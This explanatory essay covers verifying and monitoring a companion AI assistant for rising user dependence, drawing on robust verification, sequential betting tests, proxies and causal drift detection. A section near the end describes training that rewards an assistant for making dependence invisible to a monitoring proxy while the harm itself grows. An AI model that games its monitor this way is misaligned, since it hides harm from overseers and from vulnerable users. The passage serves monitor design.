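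The theorem also requires the assistant's behaviour to depend only on the current state. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations meets this condition only if the state includes its memories. Otherwise, the developer should verify the assistant directly against probabilities that change over time. This is the cautious choice because results for changing probabilities are never more favourable than results for fixed ones, a point that *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes from a 2005 paper by Iyengar.

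Even a wide set of models can leave out a response that nobody thought of. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets every transition probability vary by up to a fixed amount. In its example of companies that discharge wastewater into a river, a permitted variation of 0.05 means that a drop in water quality from high to normal is no longer certain, and the water may occasionally become even worse. By contrast, the standard algorithms that Suilen and colleagues describe usually assume that a transition is either possible in every model of the set or impossible in all of them. For instance, if the human model doesn't allow a user to become dependent again after recovering, widening the other intervals won't cover relapses.

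The main drawback, as with any pessimistic model of people, is an overcautious system. To cover a year of drift at 0.00005 per week, the set has to include users with a 0.36% chance per session. Their risk over 30 sessions is 10.3%, so the present assistant fails, and it passes only if the developer redesigns it for users who may not exist. Bajcsy and Fisac propose to limit this overcaution with a filter that intervenes only when a planned action would put the user beyond the reach of a safe fallback. They also point out that worst-case sets spare the designer from estimating how common each behaviour is. A set wide enough to include the fast-drifting tenth of users protects them even if nobody knows how many there are.

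### A model that includes the system's influence

The developer could instead include the drift in the human model, so that a user's chance of becoming dependent rises with exposure, and rises faster with a warmer assistant. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) provides a way to verify such models. Maaz and Chan developed it mainly for health care, where statistical models predict how likely a patient is to move from one condition to another. Their software takes the predictor, which may be a regression, a decision tree or a neural network, and finds the worst result over a stated range of inputs. For the companion assistant, the inputs could be warmth and exposure, with exposure ranging up to 300 sessions.

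Including the system's influence on users in the human model lets the developer verify product changes that respond to drift. For example, the assistant might send fewer reminders as a user's exposure grows. A human model without influence cannot represent how this affects dependence, so verification cannot account for any benefit. A model with influence might show that the chance per session levels off before it reaches the limit. However, including influence makes the verification problem larger and requires experiments to estimate the influence.

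A guarantee still needs a validity window even if it relies on a model that predicts how the system changes its users. If the model's predictions were correct at every level of exposure, those changes would be no reason for the guarantee to expire. But the longest experiment covered only eight weeks, and the developer can only extrapolate beyond that.

Suppose an eight-week trial shows the chance per session rising from 0.1% to 0.14%. The table shows three ways in which it could continue.

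| Course of the chance per session | Chance after a year | Risk over 30 sessions after a year | When the risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily, then levels off at week 8 | 0.14% | 4.1% | Never |
| Keeps rising by the same amount each week | 0.36% | 10.3% | Week 14.2 |
| Keeps rising by the same proportion each week | 0.89% | 23.5% | Week 12.7 |

The trial could not distinguish between these three cases. Halfway through, the chance of becoming dependent in a given session would be 0.118% if it were rising by a constant proportion and 0.120% in the other two cases. Among 2,000 people with five sessions a week, each case would produce about 12 new cases of dependence that week. Verification doesn't help either, because Maaz and Chan's method takes the predictor as given. It can prove what a curve implies at 300 sessions, but not that real users follow that curve.

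The developer could look at heavy users, some of whom reach 300 sessions within two months, but these users may have been more prone to dependence from the start. The developer could also require that the chance never falls as exposure grows, since the method allows such constraints. This rules out some optimistic curves but doesn't limit how steeply the chance can rise.

Still, the objection is partly right. A model with influence assumes that users change roughly as predicted, which is a weaker assumption than that they do not change at all. The window formula then applies only to the error in the prediction. Suppose the developer predicts that the chance will level off at 0.14%, which leaves a margin of 0.88 points. If the true chance departs from this by at most 0.00001 per week after the trial ends, the guarantee lasts another 29.6 weeks. That is far longer than the original window,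 but it depends on the 0.00001 figure, which no trial has measured at that level of exposure.

### Counting in sessions and in weeks

A window measured in weeks is accurate only if everyone uses the assistant equally often. The example's rise of 0.00005 per week is for someone who has one session a day, so it is about 0.000007 per session. At that rate, drift uses up the margin after 96 sessions, which takes less than three weeks at five sessions a day and almost two years at one session a week. A certificate with only an expiry date would stay valid too long for heavy users, who probably need its protection most. It would also count a customer who joined yesterday as having used the assistant since launch.

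Outside drift continues whether or not anyone opens the app, so counting only sessions would miss it. The table adds outside drift of 0.00001 per week to the example.

| Sessions per week | Window from use alone | Window with outside drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 7 | 13.8 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
| 35 | 2.8 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Outside drift and daily use both draw on the same margin. Outside drift alone would use it up in 69 weeks and daily use alone in 13.8, but together they use it up in 11.5. Separate limits for sessions and weeks are therefore not enough if each is calculated as if the other source of drift did not exist. The developer should either add the two kinds of drift for each user or divide the margin between them in advance.

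A count of sessions leaves out a customer's experience with other companions, and it gives a two-minute exchange the same weight as a three-hour one. Hours or messages may be better units for some harms.

### When drift accelerates

All these windows assume that drift never exceeds a fixed rate. Suppose instead that the chance per session rises by 0.00005 in the first week and that each week's rise is 10% larger than the last. A developer who measured only the first week would calculate a window of 13.8 weeks, but the same bound gives 9.1 weeks when the accelerating drift is included. By week 13.8, the 30-session risk would be 6.8%.

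Accelerating drift also leaves less time to react. At a constant rate, drift uses up half of the tolerable ε by week 6.9, and the other half lasts another 6.9 weeks. When drift accelerates, half is gone by week 5.5 and the rest lasts only 3.6 weeks. If collecting data and repeating the verification takes a month, a developer who starts at week 5.5 finishes after the guarantee has expired.

One possible cause is that attached users come back more often. If a user starts with seven sessions a week and adds one more each week, while the effect of each session stays the same, she reaches 96 sessions in 8.8 weeks instead of the 13.8 it would take at a constant seven a week. A window counted in sessions needs no correction for this, which is another reason to count sessions rather than weeks.

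Counting sessions does not help if each session affects the user more than the last, for instance because the assistant has learned what keeps the user talking. The developer then also has to assume a limit on how fast the rate of drift grows. If the rate starts at r and grows by at most a per week, drift after T weeks is at most rT + aT²/2, and the window ends when this reaches the largest tolerable ε. The developer needs at least three measurements of the same people to estimate a, and more if the measurements are noisy.

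Drift may also slow down, as the change in separation distress seems to have done in the British experiment. If so, a rate measured in the first week would make the window too short, which is a safe error. A rate measured only after that week would miss the initial jump and could make the window too long.

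## Detecting that users no longer match the model

A developer needs a runtime monitor to check the assumed limit on drift. The monitor tests the guarantee's assumptions against the behaviour of real users. Roboticists have built monitors that compare a model of one person with what that person does next. Statisticians have built population-level monitors that raise an alarm when harmful outcomes become more common than a guarantee allows.

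### Confidence in a model of one person

A robot that shares a room with people has to predict where they will walk. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a common model in which people prefer actions that bring them closer to a goal. If Q(x, u) is the value of action u to a person at position x, the model gives that action the probability

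P(u | x; β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ open to her. When β is large, the model predicts that she will almost always take the best route. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. Researchers traditionally interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. A person who walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's map will look irrational, although the fault lies with the map.

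The robot gives a probability b(β) to each of about ten values of β. After each observed action, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(β) = P(uₜ | xₜ; β) bₜ(β) / Σ P(uₜ | xₜ; β′) bₜ(β′)

After each observed action, the method raises the probability of the β values that made the action likely and lowers the probability of the others. Between observations, it moves all the probabilities slightly towards equality, so that older evidence counts for less. If the person keeps doing unexpected things, low values of β become the most probable and the predicted positions spread out across the room. The robot then takes a wider detour to keep the probability of a collision below 1%.

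The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying around them. When people avoided the unmapped spill, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its destination sooner than drones with β fixed at a high or low value.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to the safety assurance itself. An autonomous car can calculate every position another car might reach within three seconds, and this set grows as confidence in its predictions falls. Recalculating the set in traffic takes too long, so they trained a neural network in advance on a family of such sets. The car can then use the network to get the set for its current confidence in about four milliseconds.

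In one simulation, a human driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane, which the prediction model failed to predict. An autonomous car travelling at 21 metres per second detected the danger 52.46 metres before the stop line and stopped safely when it updated its confidence in the model's predictions. Without the update, it detected the danger only 10.49 metres before the line and crashed. Confidence recovered later, once the predictions had improved. In effect, the guarantee covers a wider set of human models when the current one predicts badly than when it predicts well.

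### The cost of an optimistic start

A robot's initial confidence in its model of a person affects how quickly it can detect that the model is wrong. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time in which any human behaviour could raise the robot's estimated probability that the model is wrong to 90%. The higher the robot's initial confidence (its prior), the longer this took.

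Under the update rule, a monitor that starts out confident in its human model takes longer to detect that the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives a probability of 70% to a step towards the door and 10% to each of three other steps, while β = 0 gives 25% to all four. Each unexpected step then multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by 2.5. A robot that starts with even odds becomes more than 90% confident that the model is wrong after three unexpected steps. It needs five if it starts out 90% confident in the model, and eight if it starts out 99% confident. A developer who has just verified an assistant has good reason to start with high confidence in the human model, and will therefore be slower to discover that it is wrong. Gradually returning the odds towards even helps, because it prevents a long run of good predictions from making the monitor almost certain that the model is right.

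Detection time also depends on the surroundings. In a simulated bookshop, with even odds at the start, the shortest detection time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds depending on where the person stood. In open space, she could walk directly away from the predicted goal, but in a cramped corner, every possible step was consistent with several destinations. An app may have a similar problem if it gives users few ways to behave differently. For instance, if the assistant starts every conversation, a user's reply reveals little about whether she would have come back on her own.

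### From seconds of walking to months of conversation

A developer could calculate the same kind of confidence for each user of the companion assistant. The human model would predict when she returns, how long she stays and what she talks about, and wrong predictions would lower β. The assistant would then have to allow for a wider range of probabilities that she becomes dependent and act more cautiously, perhaps by sending fewer reminders. But the robotics experiments relied on conditions that do not hold over months of conversation.

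In the drone experiment, the robot could see what it needed to predict, because cameras recorded each walker's position about 235 times a second. A developer can't observe a user's attachment directly, only its possible signs. Since β measures how well the model predicts visible actions, it could rise as a user becomes dependent, because someone who opens the app at nine every evening is easier to predict than someone who uses it now and then.

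Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot. This is plausible for a small drone over a few seconds, but induced drift consists of users' reactions to the system. If the assistant sends a reminder at nine and the user responds, the monitor records a correct prediction, even though the reminder caused the response.

The forgetting step also becomes harder to set. If old observations lose their weight within days, the monitor never accumulates enough evidence to detect a gradual change over several months. If they keep their weight for a year, a long period of accurate predictions can hide a recent change.

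The biggest difficulty is that one user provides very little evidence about a rare harm. Suppose the monitor initially treats two values as equally likely for a user's chance of becoming dependent in each session, 0.1% and 0.2%. After 300 sessions without dependence, the probability of the higher value falls only from 50% to 43%. If the user does become dependent, the odds of the higher value double, but the harm has already occurred.

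Even when the monitor is right, the assistant may lack a safe response. A car can brake, but an assistant that suddenly turns cold may distress a user who is already attached to it. Confidence in individual predictions can still help developers notice an abrupt change in someone's habits. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence to decide when to re-estimate the model. But to find out how often users become dependent, developers have to combine observations from many users.

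### A test that the developer can check at any time

Suppose the developer follows up with users as they complete 30 sessions and uses an agreed scale to determine who has become dependent. An ordinary significance test limits false alarms if the developer fixes the number of users in advance and tests once. But a monitor tests repeatedly, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Repeating a statistical test as data arrives can raise its error rate, a problem that also arises in vaccine safety monitoring. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. A standard method with a 10% error limit stayed within it when they applied the method once, but quickly exceeded it when they recalculated as data arrived. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the limit but makes the test much less sensitive.

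Testing by betting avoids this. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each result, that the next user has become dependent. The odds would be fair if exactly 5% of users became dependent. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, write the wealth after t results as

Mₜ = ∏ (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε))

where zᵢ is 1 if user i has become dependent and 0 if not, and ε is the limit, here 0.05. The stake λᵢ may depend on earlier results but not on the one about to arrive.

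To test "at most 5% become dependent" against an alternative rate of 10%, the best stake is about 1.053. The gambler's wealth doubles for each user who has become dependent (10% divided by 5%) and is multiplied by 0.947 for each who has not (90% divided by 95%). If the true rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so she can expect no profit, and at any lower rate she can expect a loss.

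The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the true rate never exceeds 5%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20. If that probability were higher, a gambler could stop at 20 and profit on average from a game with no expected profit. This 5% limit on false alarms covers the whole deployment, however often the developer checks.

If the true rate is 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207 per user. Since ln 20 is 3.00, an alarm takes about 145 users. The number varies widely by chance and would exceed 300 in slightly more than one case in ten.

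A second test can give an early warning. The verified figure was 2.96%, so the developer can test the hypothesis that the rate is at most 3% against the alternative that it is 6%. Each dependent user again doubles the wealth, and each other user multiplies it by 0.969. If the true rate is 6%, the test takes about 250 users to raise an alarm. If the true rate is 5%, which leaves no margin, it takes about 620.

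### Slow changes and late changes

A fixed bet can miss a small violation. If the true rate is 7%, the guarantee has failed, but a bet designed for 10% loses wealth on average and may never raise an alarm, because it gains only when the rate is above 7.2%. A bet designed for 7% would multiply the wealth by 1.4 or 0.979 and take about 800 users to raise an alarm. The developer doesn't know the true rate beforehand, so Timans and colleagues set each stake from the results so far, raising it as the observed average moves further above the limit.

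In the companion example, where drift is gradual, the guarantee fails after 14.2 weeks, when the risk over 30 sessions passes 5%. The fixed bet against 10% would begin to gain only when the risk reaches 7.2%, in week 30. The early-warning test begins to gain at 4.3%, which the risk reaches in week 9.5, almost five weeks before the guarantee fails. But daily users take more than four weeks to complete 30 sessions, so nearly all of that lead is gone by the time the first results arrive.

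The developer can shorten the delay by directly testing the human model's assumption about how likely a user is to become dependent in each session. Testing 0.1% against 0.2% takes about 7,700 sessions if the true chance is 0.2%, and 2,000 daily users produce that many in four days. This works only if the developer can tell soon afterwards who has become dependent. Weekly questions might be enough, though frequent questions could irritate users or change how they see the assistant.

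Detection also takes longer the later the change occurs, because the gambler loses steadily while the guarantee holds. At the verified rate of 2.96%, her wealth falls to about 0.0017 after 200 users. If the rate then jumps to 10%, recovering the losses and reaching 20 takes about 455 users instead of 145. Timans and colleagues derive the same general result. They suggest using only a sliding window of recent observations, which reacts faster but is more prone to false alarms.

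Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, in which a new test starts with every observation and an alarm is raised when any test reaches the threshold. Recently started tests have no long period of losses to recover from. The guarantee against false alarms is weaker, because it limits how short the average wait for one can be instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. With a threshold of 20, the average wait could be as short as 20 users. A threshold of 20,000 raises it to at least 20,000 users. At that threshold, a jump to 10% takes about 480 users to detect, whether it comes after 200 users or 50,000.

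### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes in the user population leave the guarantee intact. The companion assistant's users might become younger, or talk to it later at night, without becoming more likely to depend on it. The product may even be meant to cause some changes, such as lonely users seeing more of their friends. Timans and colleagues cite the argument that an effective model should affect the world. If so, some shift is a sign that the model works.

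Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for harm directly. Their method calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the error rate after deployment. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. A developer can also use a fixed limit, such as the 5% in the companion guarantee. The method works for any measure of harm with a known maximum and needs no assumption about how the population changes.

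The first experiment tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. It added several kinds of distortion to the images and counted a distortion as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although that distortion arguably looks mildest to a person. The second experiment added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. How different the data look is evidently a poor guide to how much harm a shift does.

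This method tracks the average harm since launch, so when conditions drift, a long good period can hide a recent bad one. If 2.96% of the first 1,000 users become dependent and 10% of those after them, the overall average reaches 5% only after another 408 users. The method also assumes independent observations. The test of Timans and colleagues concerns the current rate and does not require independence, so it suits data in which users influence each other or appear more than once.

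*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that also helps describe what has changed. It uses conformal test martingales, which track the winnings from bets on how strange each new observation looks. The monitor ranks each new observation's prediction error among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy gains on average. Continued winnings are therefore evidence of a change, but in the standard version the change may be harmless.

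WATCH compensates for mild changes in the inputs by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. In the companion example, if more students join, the monitor compares their outcomes mainly with those of earlier students. WATCH also separately tests the inputs alone. If both tests raise an alarm, the new users differ too much from the earlier ones for the reweighting to work. If only the main test does, similar users have begun to respond differently. In either case, finding out whether the assistant caused the change requires more than these tests, because the users must be compared with people who did not have the same exposure to it.

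On three data sets, covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect a change in how outcomes depended on inputs, while the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803. But the two alarms mean different things. WATCH detects that responses have changed, so it could also go off if users had become less prone to dependence. A developer who needs to know whether the rate is above 5% still has to test that limit.

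Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theorem by adding a missing condition, which is that the next observation can depend on earlier values but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments. The condition matters for repeated measurements of one person, because a user who grew attached and then recovered may differ from one who recovered and then grew attached again. The experiments used tables and images, and the researchers leave foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) to future work.

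### When outcomes arrive late or never

All these tests require knowing which users have become dependent. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes a blind period between a system's decision and the evidence of whether it was right. In card fraud, this period lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. For the companion assistant, it lasts at least 30 sessions, and longer if users are slow to answer questions.

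When developers cannot measure an outcome directly, they can use proxies, which are measurements that stand in for it. Possible proxies for a user's dependence on the system include the number of late-night sessions, how quickly she replies to reminders, and whether she cancels other plans to keep talking. A proxy is reliable only while its relation to the outcome stays stable.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to predict when the first would make a large error, then monitored how often the second model flagged a case. On four data sets, including house prices and health records, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the size of errors. It still flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. A proxy can therefore be useful for monitoring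 a population even if it is unreliable about any one case.

Amoukou and colleagues' limit on false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases do not become more common during deployment. They found only small violations of this condition in realistic tests, but a change to the product could cause a large one. Suppose a proxy flags 70% of dependent users and 5% of the others. The table shows what the developer would see in three situations.

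| Situation | Users who become dependent | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At verification | 2.96% | 6.9% |
| Dependence rises | 10% | 11.5% |
| A product change doubles the share of wrong flags among other users | 2.96% | 11.8% |

From the flags alone, a rise in dependence looks much like a harmless product change, such as longer replies that keep everyone in the app for more time.

A proxy also fails if the outcome changes while the inputs look the same. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every change in the inputs. When the inputs kept their usual distribution but different transactions became fraudulent, it missed the change, and no method could have detected it without outcomes. Likewise, if dependent users write the same messages at the same times as everyone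 else, the developer cannot find them in the logs.

The best approach is probably to measure a proxy for every user and the true outcome for a small random sample. Prediction-powered methods use the true outcomes to estimate the proxy's error and correct for it. Suppose the proxy flags 11.8% of all users as dependent. The developer interviews 300 users chosen at random and finds that 3% are dependent, whereas the proxy had flagged 12% of them. The proxy overstates dependence by 9 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all users is 2.8%.

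*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a test of this kind on forest data with only occasional true outcomes. When the error rate exceeded the limit, the combined test detected it much sooner than a test that used the true outcomes alone, and false alarms remained rare. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) covers the case where true outcomes arrive only at regular intervals, as from a monthly survey.

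The developer can also choose whom to interview. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) discusses research on monitoring with a limited budget for obtaining true outcomes. Some of that research uses what is already known about the cases to choose which ones to check. A developer might interview flagged users at a higher rate than others and adjust the average to account for the different rates. The results would still lack data from people who do not answer, as in the Character.AI survey.

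### Subgroups

A guarantee that covers each group of users separately needs a test for each group. If 10% of users are vulnerable and 20% of them become dependent, compared with 3% of other users, the overall rate is 4.7%. A monitor for the whole population would correctly raise no alarm if its limit were above that rate.

A test for one group can be quick when the violation is large. To test a dependence rate of 5% against one of 20% in the vulnerable group, the developer multiplies the wealth by 4 for each dependent member and by 0.842 for each of the others. If the true rate is 20%, the test needs about 21 members of the group to raise an alarm. The group makes up a tenth of users, so the developer has to follow up with about 210 people or identify members of the group in advance.

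Testing many groups increases the number of false alarms. With ten groups and an alarm threshold of 20 in each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. Timans and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own parallel tests, where the guarantee covers each test over time but not all of them together. The developer can restore the overall limit of 5% by raising each threshold to 200. In the example, detection then takes 38 members of the group instead of 21.

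Harm can also move between groups while the total stays the same. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a monitor for credit models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether borrowers with higher predicted risks still default more often, to the degree the model predicted. A similar test for the companion assistant could show that dependence now affects people whom the human model classed as low-risk, even if the overall rate is still 3%.

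Testing groups separately requires the developer to define the groups beforehand. Age and hours of use are easy to record, but the tenth of users who drift fastest may have nothing in common that the developer can observe, in which case separate tests cannot protect them.

### Privacy

Better monitoring requires knowing more about users, and their conversations with an AI companion can be among the most private things they write. A record of which users are dependent on the companion is also sensitive, because a company could use it to sell more to them.

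*Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) offers partial privacy protection. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that the published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. The paper applies this to the wealth in a betting test and processes the data in batches. In its experiment, the private test detected a rise in errors almost as quickly as the ordinary one, even with strong privacy protection.

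The noise protects people from anyone who sees only the monitor's results, such as a regulator or the public, but it does not stop the company that runs the monitor from reading the underlying conversations. To limit that access, the developer could calculate a few agreed measures on the user's device or have an independent body conduct the interviews. Small groups are where detailed monitoring is most useful, but they are also harder to protect, because hiding one person among 21 takes more noise relative to the result than hiding one among 2,000.

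### Training on the monitor's signal

A developer may be tempted to train the assistant to reduce the number a monitor produces, such as a measure of user dependence. Training would then reward anything that lowers the number, including changes that only make dependence harder to detect.

In the example above, the proxy flags 70% of dependent users. Suppose this is partly because they write that they cannot manage without the assistant. Training could produce an assistant that steers conversations away from such statements without changing the dependence. If the proxy then flags only 30% of dependent users, and 10% of users are dependent, it flags 7.5% of all users. That is close to the 6.9% flagged at verification, although the share of users who are dependent has more than tripled.

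Fraud detection has a similar problem with human opponents. Solozobov describes criminals who change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones, which defeats any monitor that looks only at inputs. An assistant can have the same effect without any intention to deceive if training repeatedly selects the versions that score well. The same selection happens without training the model when a product team tests twenty versions of a reminder and keeps the one with the fewest flags, because this also selects for whatever the proxy misses.

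A betting test's limit on false alarms does not help, because the danger here is a missed alarm. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping at least one measure, preferably interviews with randomly chosen users, out of training and product decisions. If the flagged share falls while the interviews show no improvement, the proxy has stopped measuring dependence. The developer can still redesign the assistant if the interviews reveal harm, but each such redesign makes the interviews a little less independent as a check on the next version.

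## Telling whether the system caused the change

An alarm from a runtime monitor doesn't show whether the system is responsible for the change, and the developer's response should depend on that.

Suppose that six months after launch, the companion assistant's users have a 0.15% chance per session of becoming dependent, up from 0.1%. Their risk over 30 sessions is 4.4%, still below the 5% limit. If a wave of layoffs caused the rise and is now over, the developer can put 0.15% into the human model, verify the assistant again and expect the result to last. If the assistant caused the rise, 0.15% describes users only at their present level of exposure. After another six months at the same pace, the chance would be 0.2% and the risk 5.8%, so the updated model would be out of date and the risk would exceed the limit. Sending fewer reminders might slow the rise if the assistant is causing it, but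 not if the cause is outside the system.

Updating a model is also likely to cause additional or different drift, to which the developer must then react, according to *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025). For a similar reason, it is difficult to use historical data to predict outcomes under a future model, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes. For example, six months of records from users of a warm assistant may not show how people would respond to a less warm one.

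### What ordinary drift detectors miss

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that changes with very different causes can look the same in the data. In one of their examples, doctors give a treatment mainly to severely ill patients. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as before. If nobody recorded severity, researchers cannot tell from observational data alone whether the patients or the treatment's effect changed. The same problem could arise with the companion assistant. If lonely people use it more and are also more prone to dependence, an influx of lonely users can strengthen the link between heavy use and dependence even if the assistant has not become more habit-forming.

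The data can shift even when the users have not changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in a population from faults in the software that prepares the data. For instance, an app update might start counting every reconnection as a new session. Both can produce the same shift, so detecting it does not show which one occurred.

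In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two standard drift detectors on simulated data in which predictions affected which cases arrived next. They used ADWIN to look for changes in the data's features, and it detected all but the weakest drift when paired with a simple classifier. DDM, which looks for rising error rates, never detected any drift, because this kind of feedback can make predictions more accurate. But ADWIN cannot show whether the drift it detects was caused by the predictions or by something outside the system.

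### The checkerboard test

To isolate the drift that predictions cause, the same researchers developed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which works like an experiment:

1. A fixed pattern temporarily replaces the deployed model. It divides the range of one feature into blocks and predicts class 1 and class 0 in alternate blocks, whatever the truth. After a set number of cases, called the trial length, the predictions swap.
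2. For each trial, the method compares the first cases with the last. It calculates how the density of each class changed where the pattern had predicted correctly, and how it changed where the pattern had predicted wrongly.
3. A statistical test compares the two sets of changes. A significant difference is evidence that the predictions influenced which cases arrived.

For example, people who get a loan may encourage similar people to apply, which would increase applications in whichever blocks currently receive favourable predictions. Drift from outside causes is unlikely to follow that pattern, because the pattern is arbitrary and keeps swapping.

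The researchers simulated streams of 100,000 cases, usually with a trial length of 1,000. Longer trials made weak feedback easier to detect because the effect had more time to build up. In simulations where a correct prediction made similar cases rarer, the method detected the two strongest levels of feedback in at least 94% of runs. Detection fell to half the runs when feedback was a tenth as strong as the weaker of those two levels, and to 4% when it was a hundredth as strong. When there was no feedback, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this rate low, but their significance threshold was 1%.

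Outside drift caused few problems unless sudden changes came more often than the method swapped its predictions. Gradual drift can still mislead the test if it moves a cluster of cases from one block into the next during a trial. The method also has to run before the population settles. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half, because the classifier had already brought the population to a stable state and no drift remained to detect.

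The method has been tested only on artificial feedback, which the researchers added to three real data sets. Detection was almost perfect for water quality and loans, except at the weakest level of feedback. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The method may therefore also fail for the companion assistant, whose users have a 0.1% chance per session of becoming dependent.

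A developer could test whether reminders increase dependence by sending them to half the users for three months and then to the other half. If dependence rises faster in whichever half is getting the reminders, they are probably a cause. But dependence may keep growing after a user's reminders stop, and that growth would then be counted as happening without them. The developer can avoid this by having each user either get reminders for the whole study or not get them at all.

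### How many users an experiment needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, analyse a simpler experiment that gives each case one of two predictions at random and compares the outcomes. Random assignment matters because a model's own predictions sort people into groups that already differ, so the groups' outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no influence.

If the outcome occurs with probability a in one group and b in the other, the estimated number of cases needed in each group is

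N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Suppose 2.96% of users become dependent on one version of the assistant and 5% on another. The formula gives 705 users per group. But it puts the expected result exactly at the threshold, so a trial of this size would miss the difference about half the time. By a standard power calculation, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 1,440 per group. If the difference were half as large, the figure would be about 5,050.

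For a given number of cases, some effects are therefore too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to data from a fashion site that had randomly varied the position of recommended items. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but so slightly that the test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If an assistant made lonely users more dependent and other users less so, the overall rate of dependence might not change.

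### When a safeguard alters the evidence

Some systems are supposed to change the outcomes they predict. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians may schedule follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which may keep them out of hospital. The algorithm then appears to have been wrong, although it may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the appointments.

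The companion assistant could have the same problem. In the earlier example, high-risk users have a 0.3% chance per session of becoming dependent, or 8.6% over 30 sessions. Suppose the assistant identifies these users and sends them fewer reminders, which halves their chance per session. Their observed risk over 30 sessions falls to 4.4%. A developer who uses this figure in the human model and removes the safeguard as unnecessary will bring the risk back to 8.6%.

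Feng and colleagues define performance by what would happen to each patient under each treatment. They consider three criteria. The first, average accuracy, requires enough of the algorithm's positive and negative predictions to be right. The second requires the same within each chosen subgroup. The third requires that predicted risks be no more extreme than the true risks for any group, within some tolerance. A hospital can check each criterion with data from either randomised treatment or clinicians' ordinary decisions, so there are six monitoring designs.

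| Criterion | Assumptions with randomised treatment | Assumptions with clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, and no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome |
| Accuracy in each subgroup | As above | As above |
| No overconfident predictions | Neither of these | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome |

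The accuracy designs give more weight to patients who received an unlikely treatment. A patient who had a 20% chance of the treatment she received counts as five patients. This weighting fails if some patients have no chance of receiving one of the treatments, which becomes more likely as the algorithm improves and clinicians follow it more closely. When clinicians choose the treatments, these designs also need a preliminary study of how they choose.

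The researchers simulated 12 kinds of deterioration. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, partly because the algorithm's apparent accuracy had already fallen at deployment. In other cases, it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, the one that checked for overconfidence was consistently the most sensitive, especially when the deterioration was small or affected few patients. However, its alarm may only mean that the predictions were poorly calibrated from the start. Randomisation sped up detection when outcomes worsened among treated patients, but slowed detection when outcomes worsened among untreated patients, because it left fewer patients untreated.

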